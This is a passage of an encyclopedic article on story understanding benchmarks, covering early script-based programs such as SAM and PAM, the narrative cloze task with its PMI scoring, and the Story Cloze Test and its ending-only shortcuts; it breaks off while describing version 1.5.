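# Story understanding benchmarks and claims of human-level competence

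## Stories as tests of understanding: terms, early programs and scoring

A story understanding benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well a computer program follows stories. A story, or narrative, is an account of connected events that characters cause or experience. In some benchmarks, the program must provide a missing event or the right ending. In others, it answers questions about why something happened or what a character wanted, based on texts that range from a few sentences to a whole novel. In still others, it writes a story of its own. Researchers often report the program's score beside that of a group of people on the same tasks. When the two scores are close, the result may be described as "human-level" story understanding. Whether that description is accurate depends a good deal on the test's design and on which people took it.

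### What the reader adds

Stories make good test material because even a very simple one leaves most of its events and motives unstated. Take this one:

*Nadia came home and found the back door open. The dog's bed was empty. She took the leash off its hook and drove slowly around the neighborhood. In the park a boy was sharing his sandwich with a brown terrier. When Nadia called, the terrier ran to her car.*

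No sentence describes the central event, the dog's escape. A reader infers it and places it before the first sentence, sometime while Nadia was out. The reader also infers that the dog got out through the open door, that the terrier is Nadia's, and that the slow driving is a search. By the third sentence, Nadia must believe that the dog is somewhere outside, although she hasn't seen it yet. The boy probably doesn't know whose terrier it is.

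Causal inference means working out what caused an event, or what followed from it, when the text does not say. For example, a reader might infer that the bed was empty because the dog had gone out through the door. Purposive inference means working out the goal, plan or motive behind a character's action, for example that Nadia took the leash so that she could bring the dog home. English uses "why" for both, and one question can have a good answer of either kind. If asked why Nadia drove around the neighborhood, a reader could answer "because the dog had got out" or "to find the dog."

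*A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the difference between reading a story and reading a factual text to this explanatory work. It draws on psychological research into the mental picture of events that readers update as they read. According to that research, readers index each event by its time, place, characters, causal relation to earlier events and bearing on the main character's goals, and they check which of these have changed with each new event.

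### Scripts and SAM

Programs that tried to do the same began to appear in the early 1970s. In an example from Charniak's MIT report *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (1972), a child named Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him that the paints make it look funny. Most readers will infer that she hopes Jack will give up the paints, though this is not in the text. Charniak proposed a model that related the story to background knowledge and tried to generate and answer important questions as it went along. *Demons*, a section of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, describes the mechanism, in which hearing of one event activates small processes that check for related events and otherwise do nothing. Janet's wish for the paints would activate a process that checks for anything she might do to get them, and her remark would trigger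 it.

A few months before Charniak's report, another MIT paper, *Infants in Children Stories* (Meyer, 1972), gave the working definition that most later tests share: "By understand we mean the ability to answer questions about the story."

At Yale, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson led a group that worked on single sentences before turning to stories. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, recalls the kind of exchange that prompted the shift. One person offers another a piece of chocolate, and the other replies that he has just had an ice cream cone. To take this as a "no", a program has to use knowledge beyond grammar to infer that being given food leads to eating it, that eating it leads to feeling satisfied, and that the second speaker already feels that way.

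*Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) divided the knowledge a program would need into scripts for mundane situations and plans for novel ones. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, published the same year, Schank defined a script as a predetermined causal chain of events that describes how a familiar situation normally goes. His restaurant script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef and cashier) and four scenes (entering, ordering, eating and exiting), and each action produces the conditions for the next. Words such as "diner" or "out to eat" call up the script, but only in the right context. A story about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant should not call it up. As evidence that readers have such structures, Schank noted that after "John went into the restaurant", a writer can mention "the waitress" without first introducing her.

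Script theory holds that each person learns hundreds of these routines, such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist. The psychologist Gordon Bower and his colleagues (1979) tested the theory and found that readers tended to "remember" actions that belonged to the script but were not in the text.

SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, was the Yale program that applied scripts to stories. Wendy Lehnert's 1975 paper *What Makes SAM Run?* showed it answering questions about one eight-sentence story. John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. The waiter comes to the table, John orders lobster, and the service is quick. He leaves a large tip and then leaves the restaurant, but the story never mentions eating or a bill.

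SAM first translated each sentence into Schank's notation, which reduces verbs to a small set of primitive acts. Going to a restaurant becomes a change of place, and handing over a menu becomes a change of possession. The first sentence matched the opening of the restaurant script, so SAM loaded that script and matched each later sentence to a place in it. It filled the gaps between matched sentences with events from the script. The result was one long causal chain, in which John also read the menu, ate the lobster, and got and paid the check.

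SAM then answered questions largely by finding the right place in this structure. It answered "Lobster" to "What did John eat?" and "John" to "Who paid the bill?", though the input mentions neither the eating nor the paying. For "What happened when the hostess gave John a menu?" it returned the part of the chain up to the next event in the input: John read the menu, the waiter saw him at the table, and the waiter went over.

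The question "Did the waiter give John a menu?" took more work to answer. Just "no" is correct, but a person would add that the hostess did. Lehnert's rule for finding the point of a question was to "take variation over expectation". In the script, the customer always gets a menu, but the person who hands it over can vary. SAM matched the constant part of the question to the script, identified the waiter as the focus, looked up who had handed over the menu in this story, and produced "No, the hostess gave John a menu."

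SAM answered many why-questions using a small hierarchy of goals. Eating was at the top. Below it were going to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving, in that order, and below those were minor acts such as getting a menu. SAM explained a minor act by the next goal on the middle level: the hostess gave John a menu "so John could order". It explained a middle-level act by the goal above it: John went to the restaurant so he could eat. Because paying comes after eating, SAM explained it by the next goal on the same level, saying that John paid so he could leave. SAM was inferring purposes by looking them up, which works as long as the motive is the standard one.

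Lehnert acknowledged the limits of this approach. The goals in the hierarchy are the customer's, so SAM would explain that the waiter brought the check so John could pay, though the waiter himself might say that it was his job. SAM also cannot use the script to explain why John ordered a hamburger in particular. If John's chair collapses and he sues, a program has to recognize that the chair matters. Lehnert had no general method for determining that smoke coming out of a wall is alarming while smoke from a steak house's barbecue pit is normal.

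### Plans, PAM and QUALM

Some stories follow no script. In Schank's example, a man wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and decides to get some arsenic. It would be unreasonable to give a program a script for becoming chief supervisor, and the passage would work just as well if the man wanted to be king. Readers use more general knowledge to understand it. They recognize that the man wants power, presume that somebody stands in his way, and know that arsenic kills people.

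Schank called this more general knowledge plans. His plan for getting something is to find it, get near it and take it, and each step can be done in several ways, each with its own conditions. If somebody else controls the object, the taker can, for example, ask for it, bargain, steal or threaten. The choice depends partly on whether the owner wants something in return and whether the taker is honest. To understand a story, a program can work backward through the same structure, from an act to the plan it would serve and then to the goal. Nadia's slow drive fits the finding step of a plan to get her dog back, and the leash fits the taking step.

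Robert Wilensky's program PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism), written at Yale, read stories in this way. Since characters rarely have just one goal each, he also sorted the ways goals interact. The website Cognitive Science Summaries lists five, including conflict between one character's goals; competition between different characters' goals, as with Janet and Jack over the paints; and concord, where different characters' goals help each other.

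SAM and PAM built representations of stories, and a third program, Lehnert's QUALM, answered questions about the stories. QUALM sorted questions into 13 classes, because a question about a cause and a question about a goal need different searches even when both begin with "why". *A Computational Theory of Human Question Answering* (Lehnert, 1981) presented QUALM as a simulation of how people answer each other's questions.

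It was in her 1977 work on question answering that Lehnert made a claim which later test makers have often repeated. Since one can devise a question about any aspect of comprehending a text, she argued, the ability to answer questions is the strongest possible demonstration of understanding. This seems right, or close to right, for an examiner who is free to ask anything. It is weaker for a fixed list of questions, and weaker still when the people who built the program also chose the story, as they did at Yale. SAM's answers about the lobster are correct, but they are poor evidence of how it would have done with Nadia's dog. (The philosopher John Searle later made a more radical objection, that even perfect answers from Schank's programs would show no understanding.)

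### From hand-built knowledge to collections of stories

In 1975 SAM had three regular scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants, and the restaurant script alone took up about 64,000 characters. People have hundreds of scripts. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could put in every possible script. A script for being pulled over for speeding would work well, as would one for hearing from a teacher that you are getting a B, but there is no end to such scripts. Their solution was general planning knowledge. Each rule applied to more situations, but somebody still had to write the rules.

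Researchers later had programs learn typical sequences of events, known as event chains, from large amounts of text. They also began to test programs on collections of stories that the programmers had not written. One early collection was a small set of reading exercises from the publisher Remedia, on which a program had to pick the sentence that best answered a question. In 1999 Lynette Hirschman and colleagues reported 40% accuracy with a method that mostly compared the words of the question with the words of each sentence, ignoring their order and using no scripts or goals. In 2001 another group collected 75 stories from a Canadian broadcaster's website for children and wrote 650 questions about them by hand.

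Making these collections by hand also limited their size. For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid online workers $4.00 a story to write 500 children's stories and 2,000 questions about them. They wanted a method that could scale to at least 5,000 stories, partly so they could refresh the test before systems overfitted to the old questions. Using many writers would also add variety, and stories written for the purpose carry no copyright problem. The stories are fiction, so a system cannot find the answers in an encyclopedia.

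Anyone could trace an answer from SAM to the line of the script that produced it. A percentage score over 2,000 questions covers far more material but doesn't show how a system reached its answers, so the evidence that the system understood the stories has to come from the design of the test.

### The parts of a test

Every such test starts from source stories, which have included children's stories, novels, film and television scripts, news, and short pieces written for the test. Test makers use these to make items. An item is one question together with its story, its correct answer, and any answer options. Distractors are wrong options written or selected to look plausible.

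Good distractors are hard to write. If a question asks for a dog's name and only one of the four options appears in the story, a system can pick that option without understanding the story. Richardson and colleagues therefore used software to check that whenever the correct answer appeared in the story, at least two distractors did too. One of their sample items asks for the name of a turtle who is always in trouble, with the options Fries, Pudding, James and Jane. The item passes the check because all four words appear in the story. But Fries and Pudding are foods, so a system that can only recognize typical names can still narrow the options to James and Jane.

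Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by accuracy, the share of items the system gets right. When the system writes its own answer, it is graded by a person, a formula that counts words shared with a reference answer, or an LLM judge, a large language model that replaces the human grader. The format also affects what the score measures. Sang and colleagues point out that fill-in-the-blank tests on short snippets mostly require local inference, while a summary draws on writing ability as well as comprehension.

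Chance level is the score to expect from random guessing, 25% with four options and 50% with two. It matters more than it may seem to. If a system knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses at the rest among *n* options, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

A system that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 62.5% with four options and 75% with two. Chance also affects scores more on small tests. On 200 two-option items, a system that guesses every answer will score between about 43% and 57% 95% of the time.

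A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items, and it is the standard for "human level". Stating the group matters because hurried online workers and paid experts can score quite differently on the same test.

A shortcut is a pattern in the test items that reveals the answer without the reasoning the test makers intended. Suppose the writers of a four-option test worked harder on the right answers than the wrong ones, so the longest option is correct in 70% of the items. A program that always picks the longest option will score 70%.

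To look for shortcuts, researchers can run a partial-input control, in which they withhold part of each item, such as the story, and see how well a system does without it. Suppose an item asks why Nadia took the leash off its hook and offers four answers: to bring back her dog, to tie up a boat, to prop the door open, or to give the boy a present. Almost anyone could choose the right answer without the story. If a model scores 68% on a test of such items without the stories and 74% with them, only the six-point difference is evidence that the stories helped. The model may have used the stories on other items too, but researchers can't tell from the scores. A low score on this control is only partly reassuring, because some shortcuts depend on the story. For instance, if the right answer tends to repeat words from the story's last sentence, removing the story hides that shortcut, and researchers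 need a different control to find it.

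## Predicting the missing event in a chain

In *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (2008), Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford University described a program that learned which events go together without hand-built scripts, by counting them in about a million news articles. To measure what it had learned, they proposed the narrative cloze, named after the cloze, an older language test in which a person fills in a missing word. In the narrative cloze, the program has to work out a missing event from the other events in the story.

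### How the 2008 method works

The program first parses each article to find the subject and object of every verb. It then links the expressions that refer to the same person or thing, a step known as coreference resolution. Take this invented report:

*Police arrested Daniel Ortiz outside a bank on Monday. He confessed that night. In June a judge sentenced him to four years.*

Once the program has linked "Daniel Ortiz", "he" and "him", it records each verb involving him and his grammatical role: (arrest, object), (confess, subject) and (sentence, object). It drops the bank, the judge and the four years. It keeps the roles because they connect events. When one person pushes another, the object of "push" is likely to be the subject of "fall".

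The three pairs make up Ortiz's event chain, a partly ordered set of events that share one participant, whom Chambers and Jurafsky called the protagonist. They estimated the order of events in a separate step, and the narrative cloze doesn't use that order.

To learn which events belong together, the program counts how often each pair of events shares a participant across the whole collection. Raw counts would mislead it, because very common events turn up beside almost everything. Chambers and Jurafsky therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two events occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

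PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ]

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share of all counted pairs that consist of *a* and *b*, and *P*(*a*) is the share of all events that are *a*. Unrelated events have a PMI of about zero, and events that occur together more often than chance would predict have a positive one. To fill a gap in a chain, the program adds up the PMI of each event in its vocabulary with every remaining event in the chain, then sorts the candidates by their totals.

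Suppose a tester removes (sentence, object) from Ortiz's chain. The training collection contains 1,000,000 events and 1,000,000 pairs, in which (arrest, object) occurs 2,000 times and (confess, subject) 500 times. These are invented counts for three candidates:

| Candidate | Occurrences | Pairs with (arrest, object) | Pairs with (confess, subject) | Total PMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (handcuff, object) | 20 | 8 | 1 | 9.90 |
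| (sentence, object) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 7.60 |
| (say, subject) | 100,000 | 300 | 60 | 0.59 |

"Sentence" and "arrest" make up 100 of the million pairs, a share of 0.0001. If they were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.002 × 0.001, or 0.000002. The real share is 50 times as large, and the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91. The same calculation for "sentence" and "confess" gives a ratio of 40 and a logarithm of 3.69, and the two logarithms add up to 7.60. "Say" occurs with "arrest" three times as often as "sentence" does, but it is so common overall that its ratios with "arrest" and "confess" are only 1.5 and 1.2.

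The right answer therefore ranks second, behind "handcuff", whose score is based on nine pairs. PMI tends to give rare events high scores, and Chambers and Jurafsky applied a discount to reduce this effect. In an example from their real data, where someone pleaded, admitted something and was convicted, the top candidate for the missing event was (sentence, object), followed by "parole" and "fire".

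### Average rank and recall

For their test, Chambers and Jurafsky picked 100 news articles at random and kept the 69 that had a chain of at least five events. Most of the others were interviews, recipes and other texts that don't tell a story. From each article they extracted by hand the chain of the participant with the most events, leaving out quotations, forms of "be" and repeated events. They then removed one event at a time, which gave 740 tests.

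The score was the average rank of the right answer, so lower is better. The baseline program treated two verbs as related if they appeared in the same article, even if they shared no participant. With about 9,000 verbs to rank, it averaged 1,826. Counting only verbs that shared a participant lowered the average to 1,160, an improvement of 36.5%. Both programs ignored grammatical roles. The full method, which also had to get the role right, averaged 1,908.

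Following one participant clearly helps predict the missing event, but the correct verb still ranked behind more than a thousand others on average. People could not be expected to do the task perfectly either. Chambers and Jurafsky offered it only as a way to compare systems and did not claim that people could solve it.

Average rank also has the weakness that a few bad misses can dominate it. If a program ranks the right answers to five tests at 2, 4, 9, 30 and 4,955, its average rank is 1,000. Later researchers mostly used recall at a cut-off, the share of tests in which the right answer is in the top 10, 25 or 50. The same program has a recall at 50 of 80%.

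Jans, Bethard and colleagues introduced this measure to the task in *Skip N-grams and Ranking Functions for Predicting Script Events* (2012). They pointed out that a program with a larger vocabulary produces a longer list, so average rank penalizes it more when the right answer comes last.

### Order, more participants and neural networks

Jans and colleagues also replaced PMI with the probability of one event given another that came earlier in the text. If "arrest" came first in all of its pairs in the Ortiz example, "say" would move to the top of the list, because its probability after "arrest" would be 300/2,000, or 0.15, against 0.05 for "sentence" and 0.004 for "handcuff".

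On a collection of 788,245 Reuters news articles, this method had a recall at 50 of 51.8%, compared with 19.5% for PMI and 16.9% for a version of PMI that took account of order. The method counted skip-grams, which are pairs of events with up to two others between them, as well as pairs of neighboring events. Including skip-grams raised recall from 48.9% to 51.8%, probably because it gave the program many more pairs to learn from.

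Jans and colleagues also tried 437 fairy tales. Recall was lower than for news, at 33.8%, even though fairy tales have plainer plots and one might expect their missing events to be easier to predict. Jans and colleagues attributed the lower recall to the smaller amount of text.

A chain with one participant leaves out much of what happened. From "Mary emailed Jim and he responded to her", it can record that Mary emailed and got a response, but not that the response came from the person she emailed. Pichotta and Mooney (2014), in *Statistical Script Learning with Multi-Argument Events*, kept up to three participants for each event: the subject, the object and one introduced by a preposition. Their system had to predict the verb with all its participants in place. Its recall at 10 was 24.5%, compared with 20.9% for a system that combined separate chains for each participant.

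Counting whole events treats "the plane flew" and "the plane flew over land" as unrelated. In *Learning Statistical Scripts with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Pichotta and Mooney switched to a neural network that takes in an event one component at a time, so that what it learns about "flew" in one event applies to others. Their summary of this work, *Statistical Script Learning with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), reports recall at 25 of 15.2% for the network and 12.4% for a method that counted pairs of events. On a scale from 0 to 5, online workers gave the network's predictions an average rating of 3.67 and the pair-counting method's 2.21.

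These ratings were useful because a sensible prediction can still be wrong. Another of their networks worked directly on sentences. Given "White died two days after Curly Bill shot him", it predicted that he was buried at a cemetery. The next sentence in the actual text was about the testimony White gave before he died. The burial gets no credit under exact-match scoring, although most readers would surely accept that it happened.

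### High scores without the story

In 2014, Pichotta and Mooney introduced a baseline that ranks events only by how common they are in the training text. It is in effect a partial-input control that withholds the whole story. When the task was to predict a verb and one participant's role, the baseline had a recall at 10 of 29.7%, slightly better than the 28.2% of the method from Jans and colleagues, which did use the story.

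Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015), in *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, made the problem harder to ignore. They used an ordinary language model, a program trained to predict the next item in a sequence, and fed it events in place of words. Each prediction drew on the two or four events before it. On 17,836 tests, recall at 50 was as follows:

| Method | Recall at 50 |
| --- | --- |
| PMI | 28.6% |
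| Event frequency alone | 48.0% |
| Probability given other events (Jans and colleagues) | 48.3% |
| Language model, four events of context | 56.8% |

Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models were the better way to learn scripts or the narrative cloze was a poor test of script knowledge, but they did not say which. Their data gives some reason to suspect the test. Almost a third of the items came from chains of just two events, so models had to predict the missing event from only one other. Chambers and Jurafsky had required at least five events per chain.

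Chambers returned to the question in 2017 with *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, which argues for the second conclusion but adds that the test had changed since 2008. Researchers had begun to extract the test chains automatically, to include every participant's chain instead of only the central one, and to supply the missing event's position in the text. They had also stopped removing repeated events. Chambers dated the changes to the 2012 paper by Jans and colleagues, who had said they were following the original procedure.

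Repeated events can raise the score of a program that always gives the same answer. One chain in the newer style has ten events, and five of them are "said". A program that always answers "said" gets half of the ten tests right. Under the 2008 rules, the chain has six different events, so the same program gets one in six right. Forms of "said" made up 20% of the data.

To show how much frequency affected the scores, Chambers reran the main methods on 1,000 automatically extracted chains. PMI had a recall at 50 of 3.8%, compared with 33.8% for frequency alone. When he excluded rare events from PMI's list of candidates, which would remove "handcuff" from the table above, its recall rose to 39.1%. This one frequency threshold closed most of the gap, though earlier papers had taken PMI's low scores as evidence that it was a poor way to learn about events.

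Chambers also compared the predictions themselves. For a chain that included "scored" and "headed", the frequency baseline predicted "said", "have" and "had", while PMI predicted "scored", "beat" and "played". The second list looks much more like knowledge of a sport, though Chambers said he was not arguing for PMI.

Automatic extraction also puts software errors into the answer key. If the software wrongly links "him" in the Ortiz report to another man, "sentence" goes into that man's chain and counts as a right answer there. A model trained on the same software's output can learn its recurring mistakes and get credit for reproducing them.

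Chambers recommended that people check the chains, keep the events that matter to the situation and leave out reporting verbs such as "said". He cited the Story Cloze Test, a hand-written successor he had helped create, as meeting these requirements.

### Is prediction part of understanding?

In 2014, Pichotta and Mooney defended the narrative cloze on the reasonable grounds that a good script system should be able to predict the events a text reports, and that a fully automatic test has advantages. Prediction does seem to be part of knowing how a situation goes, since anyone familiar with arrests should find "sentenced" a more likely next step than "yawned". Their 2016 network beat the pair-counting method both on recall and in people's ratings, which also counts in the test's favor.

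However, they acknowledged that writers tend to leave out whatever readers will infer anyway, which seriously limits the narrative cloze. A tester could not remove John's meal from SAM's restaurant story, or the dog's escape from the story about Nadia, because neither event is in the text. The narrative cloze can only cover events that somebody thought worth stating, so even with better extraction it would miss many of the inferences that make stories a good test.

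### The multiple-choice version

Granroth-Wilding and Clark (2016) wanted to distinguish events as specific as putting money in a clubhouse and putting a robber in jail, but that much detail makes the list of possible events too long to rank. *What Happens Next?* therefore introduced the multiple choice narrative cloze, in which a system sees a series of events and picks the next one from five options. One option is the event from the article, and the other four are random events from elsewhere in the collection, with the names changed to fit.

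In one item, a man named Giardino dies, attends a reunion, holds a position, leads an effort, improves an operation and proposes a cut, among other things. The options for the missing event are that he receives a response, drives a mile, seems, discovers a truth or modernizes a procedure. The death comes first because the events follow the order of the text, which reads like an obituary. "Seems" is an option because the software kept the verb and dropped the rest of the phrase.

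Granroth-Wilding and Clark removed the ten most frequent events from the test chains, so common events such as "have" were no longer safe guesses. Random guessing would score 20%. PMI scored 30.5%, and their neural network scored 49.6%, which is the score expected from answering about 37% of the questions correctly and guessing at random on the rest.

It's less clear how much of a story the network needed. It scored each option against every earlier event separately and averaged the results, so the order of those events could not affect its answers. Because the wrong options were chosen at random, a system could also do well by matching topics. One that associates "modernize" with "operation" and "position" could rank the procedure above the mile without following Giardino's career.

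Later systems scored higher. *EventGround* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested several on 10,000 items. A language model with about 350 million parameters, trained on another 140,331 items, scored 65.7%, and adding a large database of related events raised its score to 66.1%. The paper did not test ChatGPT on these items because most were longer than the input it accepted in 2023. Current models accept far longer inputs, but these results don't show how they would score.

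The results also don't show how close any system has come to human performance. Granroth-Wilding and Clark had people try the items only informally and left a proper human study for later. The informal trial showed that extraction errors and random distractors caused problems, though in their judgment not often enough to invalidate the comparison between systems. Without a human baseline, 66% could be far below what people achieve or close to the highest score that such noisy items allow.

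### Event prediction today

The original test is now rarely used as a benchmark. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) surveyed 78 benchmarks relevant to narrative understanding and found events nearly absent from current evaluations.

Researchers still use event prediction, but for other purposes. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) had language models fill in a masked event in each of 156 storylines. Few models exceeded 50% accuracy, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Telling a model what type of event was missing often helped considerably. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses prediction to study the models themselves, testing whether features of the next event can be decoded from a model as it writes a story. In all 12 comparisons for the next event, decoding from the model worked better than predicting from the text alone.

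In a small study in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024), thirteen online participants and ChatGPT tried to predict the next clause of a story. The researchers judged by hand whether each prediction had essentially the same meaning as the original, so, unlike with exact matching, a paraphrase counted as correct. ChatGPT correctly predicted eight clauses that none of the six or seven people who tried each one got right. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was better than the average person at this task, but added that it may have memorized the stories. If the stories were in its training data, a problem known as contamination, ChatGPT could have recalled the clauses rather than predicted them.

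## Choosing the right ending: the Story Cloze Test

The Story Cloze Test gives a system the first four sentences of a story and two candidates for the fifth, and the system has to pick the right one. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues proposed it in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) as a replacement for the narrative cloze, on which programs could score well by always predicting common events. They also wanted to avoid news articles, from which a program can learn little about everyday life.

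### Writing the stories and endings

The Story Cloze Test first required a supply of simple stories. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, 932 workers wrote 49,255 acceptable five-sentence stories at an average of 26 cents per story. This collection, ROCStories, later grew to about 98,000 stories.

Workers could write about any subject, but each sentence was limited to 70 characters. The story had to be realistic and free of irrelevant detail, with a clear beginning and ending and something happening in between. The instructions gave a story in which a puppy challenges a kitten to a game of basketball as a bad example, and the same plot with Bill and Sam as a good one. The stories didn't have to be dramatic, as long as the events were causally linked and shared some characters.

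To make test items, Mostafazadeh and colleagues took 13,500 of the stories, showed workers only the first four sentences, and asked for a right ending and a wrong ending to each. Both endings had to involve a character from the story. Both also had to be realistic and sensible when read alone, so that a system couldn't reject the wrong one as nonsense without reading the story. Here is one finished item:

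| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Sentence 1 | Karen was assigned a roommate her first year of college. |
| Sentence 2 | Her roommate asked her to go to a nearby city for a concert. |
| Sentence 3 | Karen agreed happily. |
| Sentence 4 | The show was absolutely exhilarating. |
| Right ending | Karen became good friends with her roommate. |
| Wrong ending | Karen hated her roommate. |

Nothing in the story rules out the wrong ending. A reader rejects it because a great night out usually brings two new roommates closer.

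Other workers then checked the items. Three rated each opening with its right ending, and three rated it with its wrong ending, on a scale of −1, 0 and 1 for whether it made sense as a story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept an item only if every rating was 1 for the right version and 0 for the wrong one. That left 3,742 items, just over a quarter, which they divided at random into validation and test sets of 1,871 each. They reported human accuracy of 100%, which follows from the filter, because it had removed every item on which the raters disagreed.

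### The first results and the 2017 competition

On 1,871 two-option items, a program that guesses at random scores between about 48% and 52% in 95% of runs. Six of the nine programs in the 2016 paper scored within that range, including the event-chain method of Chambers and Jurafsky, which scored 47.8% with counts from news articles and 49.4% with counts from ROCStories. This method records only a verb and its grammatical relations, so it treats going to a homeless shelter and going to the beach as the same event. The best program, a neural network trained on ROCStories to match openings with their endings, scored 58.5%.

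These results seemed to show that shallow methods could not do well on the test. Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it "safe to say" that any model that performed well would show some deeper understanding of stories.

A year later, a workshop on the meaning of words, sentences and longer texts used the test for its shared task, or competition. *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, 2017) reports that all eight teams beat the earlier record, with scores from 60.4% to 75.2%. However, the winning team, from the University of Washington, had also tried answering without the stories and scored less than three points lower.

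### Answering from the endings alone

*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest kind of partial-input control. The team gave only the endings to a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text to choose between two labels. The features were the number of words, sequences of up to five words, and sequences of four characters. In the word sequences, the team replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels so that the classifier would learn sentence patterns rather than topics.

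Schwartz and colleagues trained the classifier on the endings in the validation set. It labeled 64.5% of the test endings correctly when it classified each one separately. The Story Cloze Test is easier than this task because each item has exactly one right ending. When the classifier gave both endings the same label, Schwartz and colleagues reversed the label with lower confidence, which raised accuracy to 72.4%. A system would get about the same score by reliably answering 45% of the items correctly and guessing the rest.

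To reach 75.2%, they added a neural language model that had learned from ROCStories and did read the openings. Choosing the ending to which this model gave the higher probability after the story worked badly, with 55% accuracy, because some sentences are improbable in any setting. They therefore divided by the probability of the ending on its own:

*P*(ending | story) / *P*(ending)

The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI of the story and the ending, the same measure Chambers and Jurafsky used for pairs of events. Using it raised the language model's accuracy to 67.7%, which was still below the score of the classifier given only the endings.

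Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017), in *Pay Attention to the Ending*, independently found a similar result. Their neural network scored 74.7% with the stories and 72.5% without them, so the four-sentence stories added only 2.2 points. They argued that any meaningful system for the task would have to beat the best ending-only score, which is much higher than the 50% expected from guessing.

### What gave the answers away

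Cai and colleagues tested four simple rules on the endings:

| Rule for choosing an ending | Share of items where it applies | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More positive in sentiment | 65.9% | 58.7% |
| Fewer negation words, such as "not" and "never" | 20.7% | 55.4% |
| More probable according to a simple language model | 100% | 54.6% |
| Longer | 100% | 53.2% |

The accuracy column covers all items, including those where a rule gives no answer. If those items were scored as guesses, the negation rule was right on about 76% of the items it applied to. The Karen item fits the pattern, since its right ending is longer and more cheerful than the wrong one.

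None of these rules alone comes close to 72%, but a classifier can combine them with many other weak signs. Schwartz and colleagues found that right endings used more pronouns, adjectives and "and", while wrong endings were more likely to start with a name and finish with a common noun.

The same worker wrote both endings of an item, so these differences come from the two tasks rather than from differences in skill between writers. A right ending finishes a story the writer has just read. A wrong ending has to make sense on its own and keep a character from the story, but still not fit. An easy way to write one is to contradict what the character would naturally do or feel next. The wrong endings in two of three sample items from the 2017 competition do this: a man who has been trying to crush his coffee beans turns out not to like coffee much, and a woman searching for her phone no longer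 wants it. The rule that each ending must make sense alone excluded nonsense but didn't prevent these contradictions.

Schwartz and colleagues also proposed a psychological explanation, which they presented as a hypothesis that needed more research. Deliberately writing an ending that doesn't fit may put people in a state of mind similar to lying. Earlier studies had found that people use fewer pronouns and more negative words when they lie, and the wrong endings had the same features.

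Another of their comparisons, in which neither group of endings was wrong, gives better evidence for the effect of the task. Their classifier could distinguish the fifth sentences of complete ROCStories from the new right endings with 68.5% accuracy. The original endings were longer, averaging 11 words against 8.75, and had more exclamation marks. Apparently people write differently when they finish their own story than when they finish somebody else's.

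General knowledge, as well as style, can help identify the right ending without the story. Cai and colleagues gave 100 pairs of endings, without the stories, to a native English speaker who knew the test, and he chose correctly in 78. In one pair, either a person's new glasses cure his headaches or an optometrist gives him comfortable sneakers. A reader with some common sense can tell which is likelier without the story. The estimate is rough because it comes from one person and 100 pairs, but it suggests that a system with good general knowledge would score far above 50% on the endings alone, even if it ignored style.

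The competition's organizers left open whether the classifier that scored 72.4% had picked up on a quirk of how this test was made or something general about how stories end. The sentiment rule could be a bit of both, since everyday stories may well tend to end happily.

### Ignoring the first three sentences

Giving a model more of the story does not always help it choose the right ending. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018) used a network trained on a large collection of books to turn each sentence into a list of 4,800 numbers, then gave these lists to a small classifier. The classifier scored 72.6% with only the endings and 76.5% with the story's fourth sentence added, but 71.6% with all four sentences, slightly worse than with no story.

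They offered two possible reasons. The first is that fewer continuations remain plausible as a story nears its end, so a reader who goes by what usually follows the last sentence will often be right, and earlier sentences may only add uncertainty. The second is that the workers may have concentrated on the fourth sentence when they wrote the endings. A more mundane explanation is that the full-story version needed an extra network to combine the four sentences, and fewer than 1,900 items may not have been enough to train it. The last-sentence version just added two lists of numbers.

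Their results also show that the systems picked up the shortcut from the validation set. ROCStories contains no wrong endings, so a system that learns from it has to use random sentences from other stories as its wrong examples. The ending-only classifier scored 60.8% with that training and 72.6% after learning from the validation set, where workers had written the wrong endings under the same instructions as in the test set.

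### Version 1.5

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (2018), Sharma, Allen and colleagues, including two of the test's creators, looked for ways to write items without these biases. They judged each method with an ending-only classifier they had built, which scored 71.5% on the original test. They also noticed new clues, such as the word "pizza", which was common in wrong endings, perhaps because workers who needed to replace an object with an unsuitable one chose the first that came to mind.

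After collecting 5,000 new five-sentence stories, they compared two ways of getting endings. In the first, workers again wrote a right and a wrong ending, but were told to keep them on the same subject, similar in tone where possible, and within two words of each other in length. In the second, the original fifth sentence was the right ending, and another worker edited it so that the story no longer made sense. The edit could change the sentence's length by at most three words and had to do more than insert "not".

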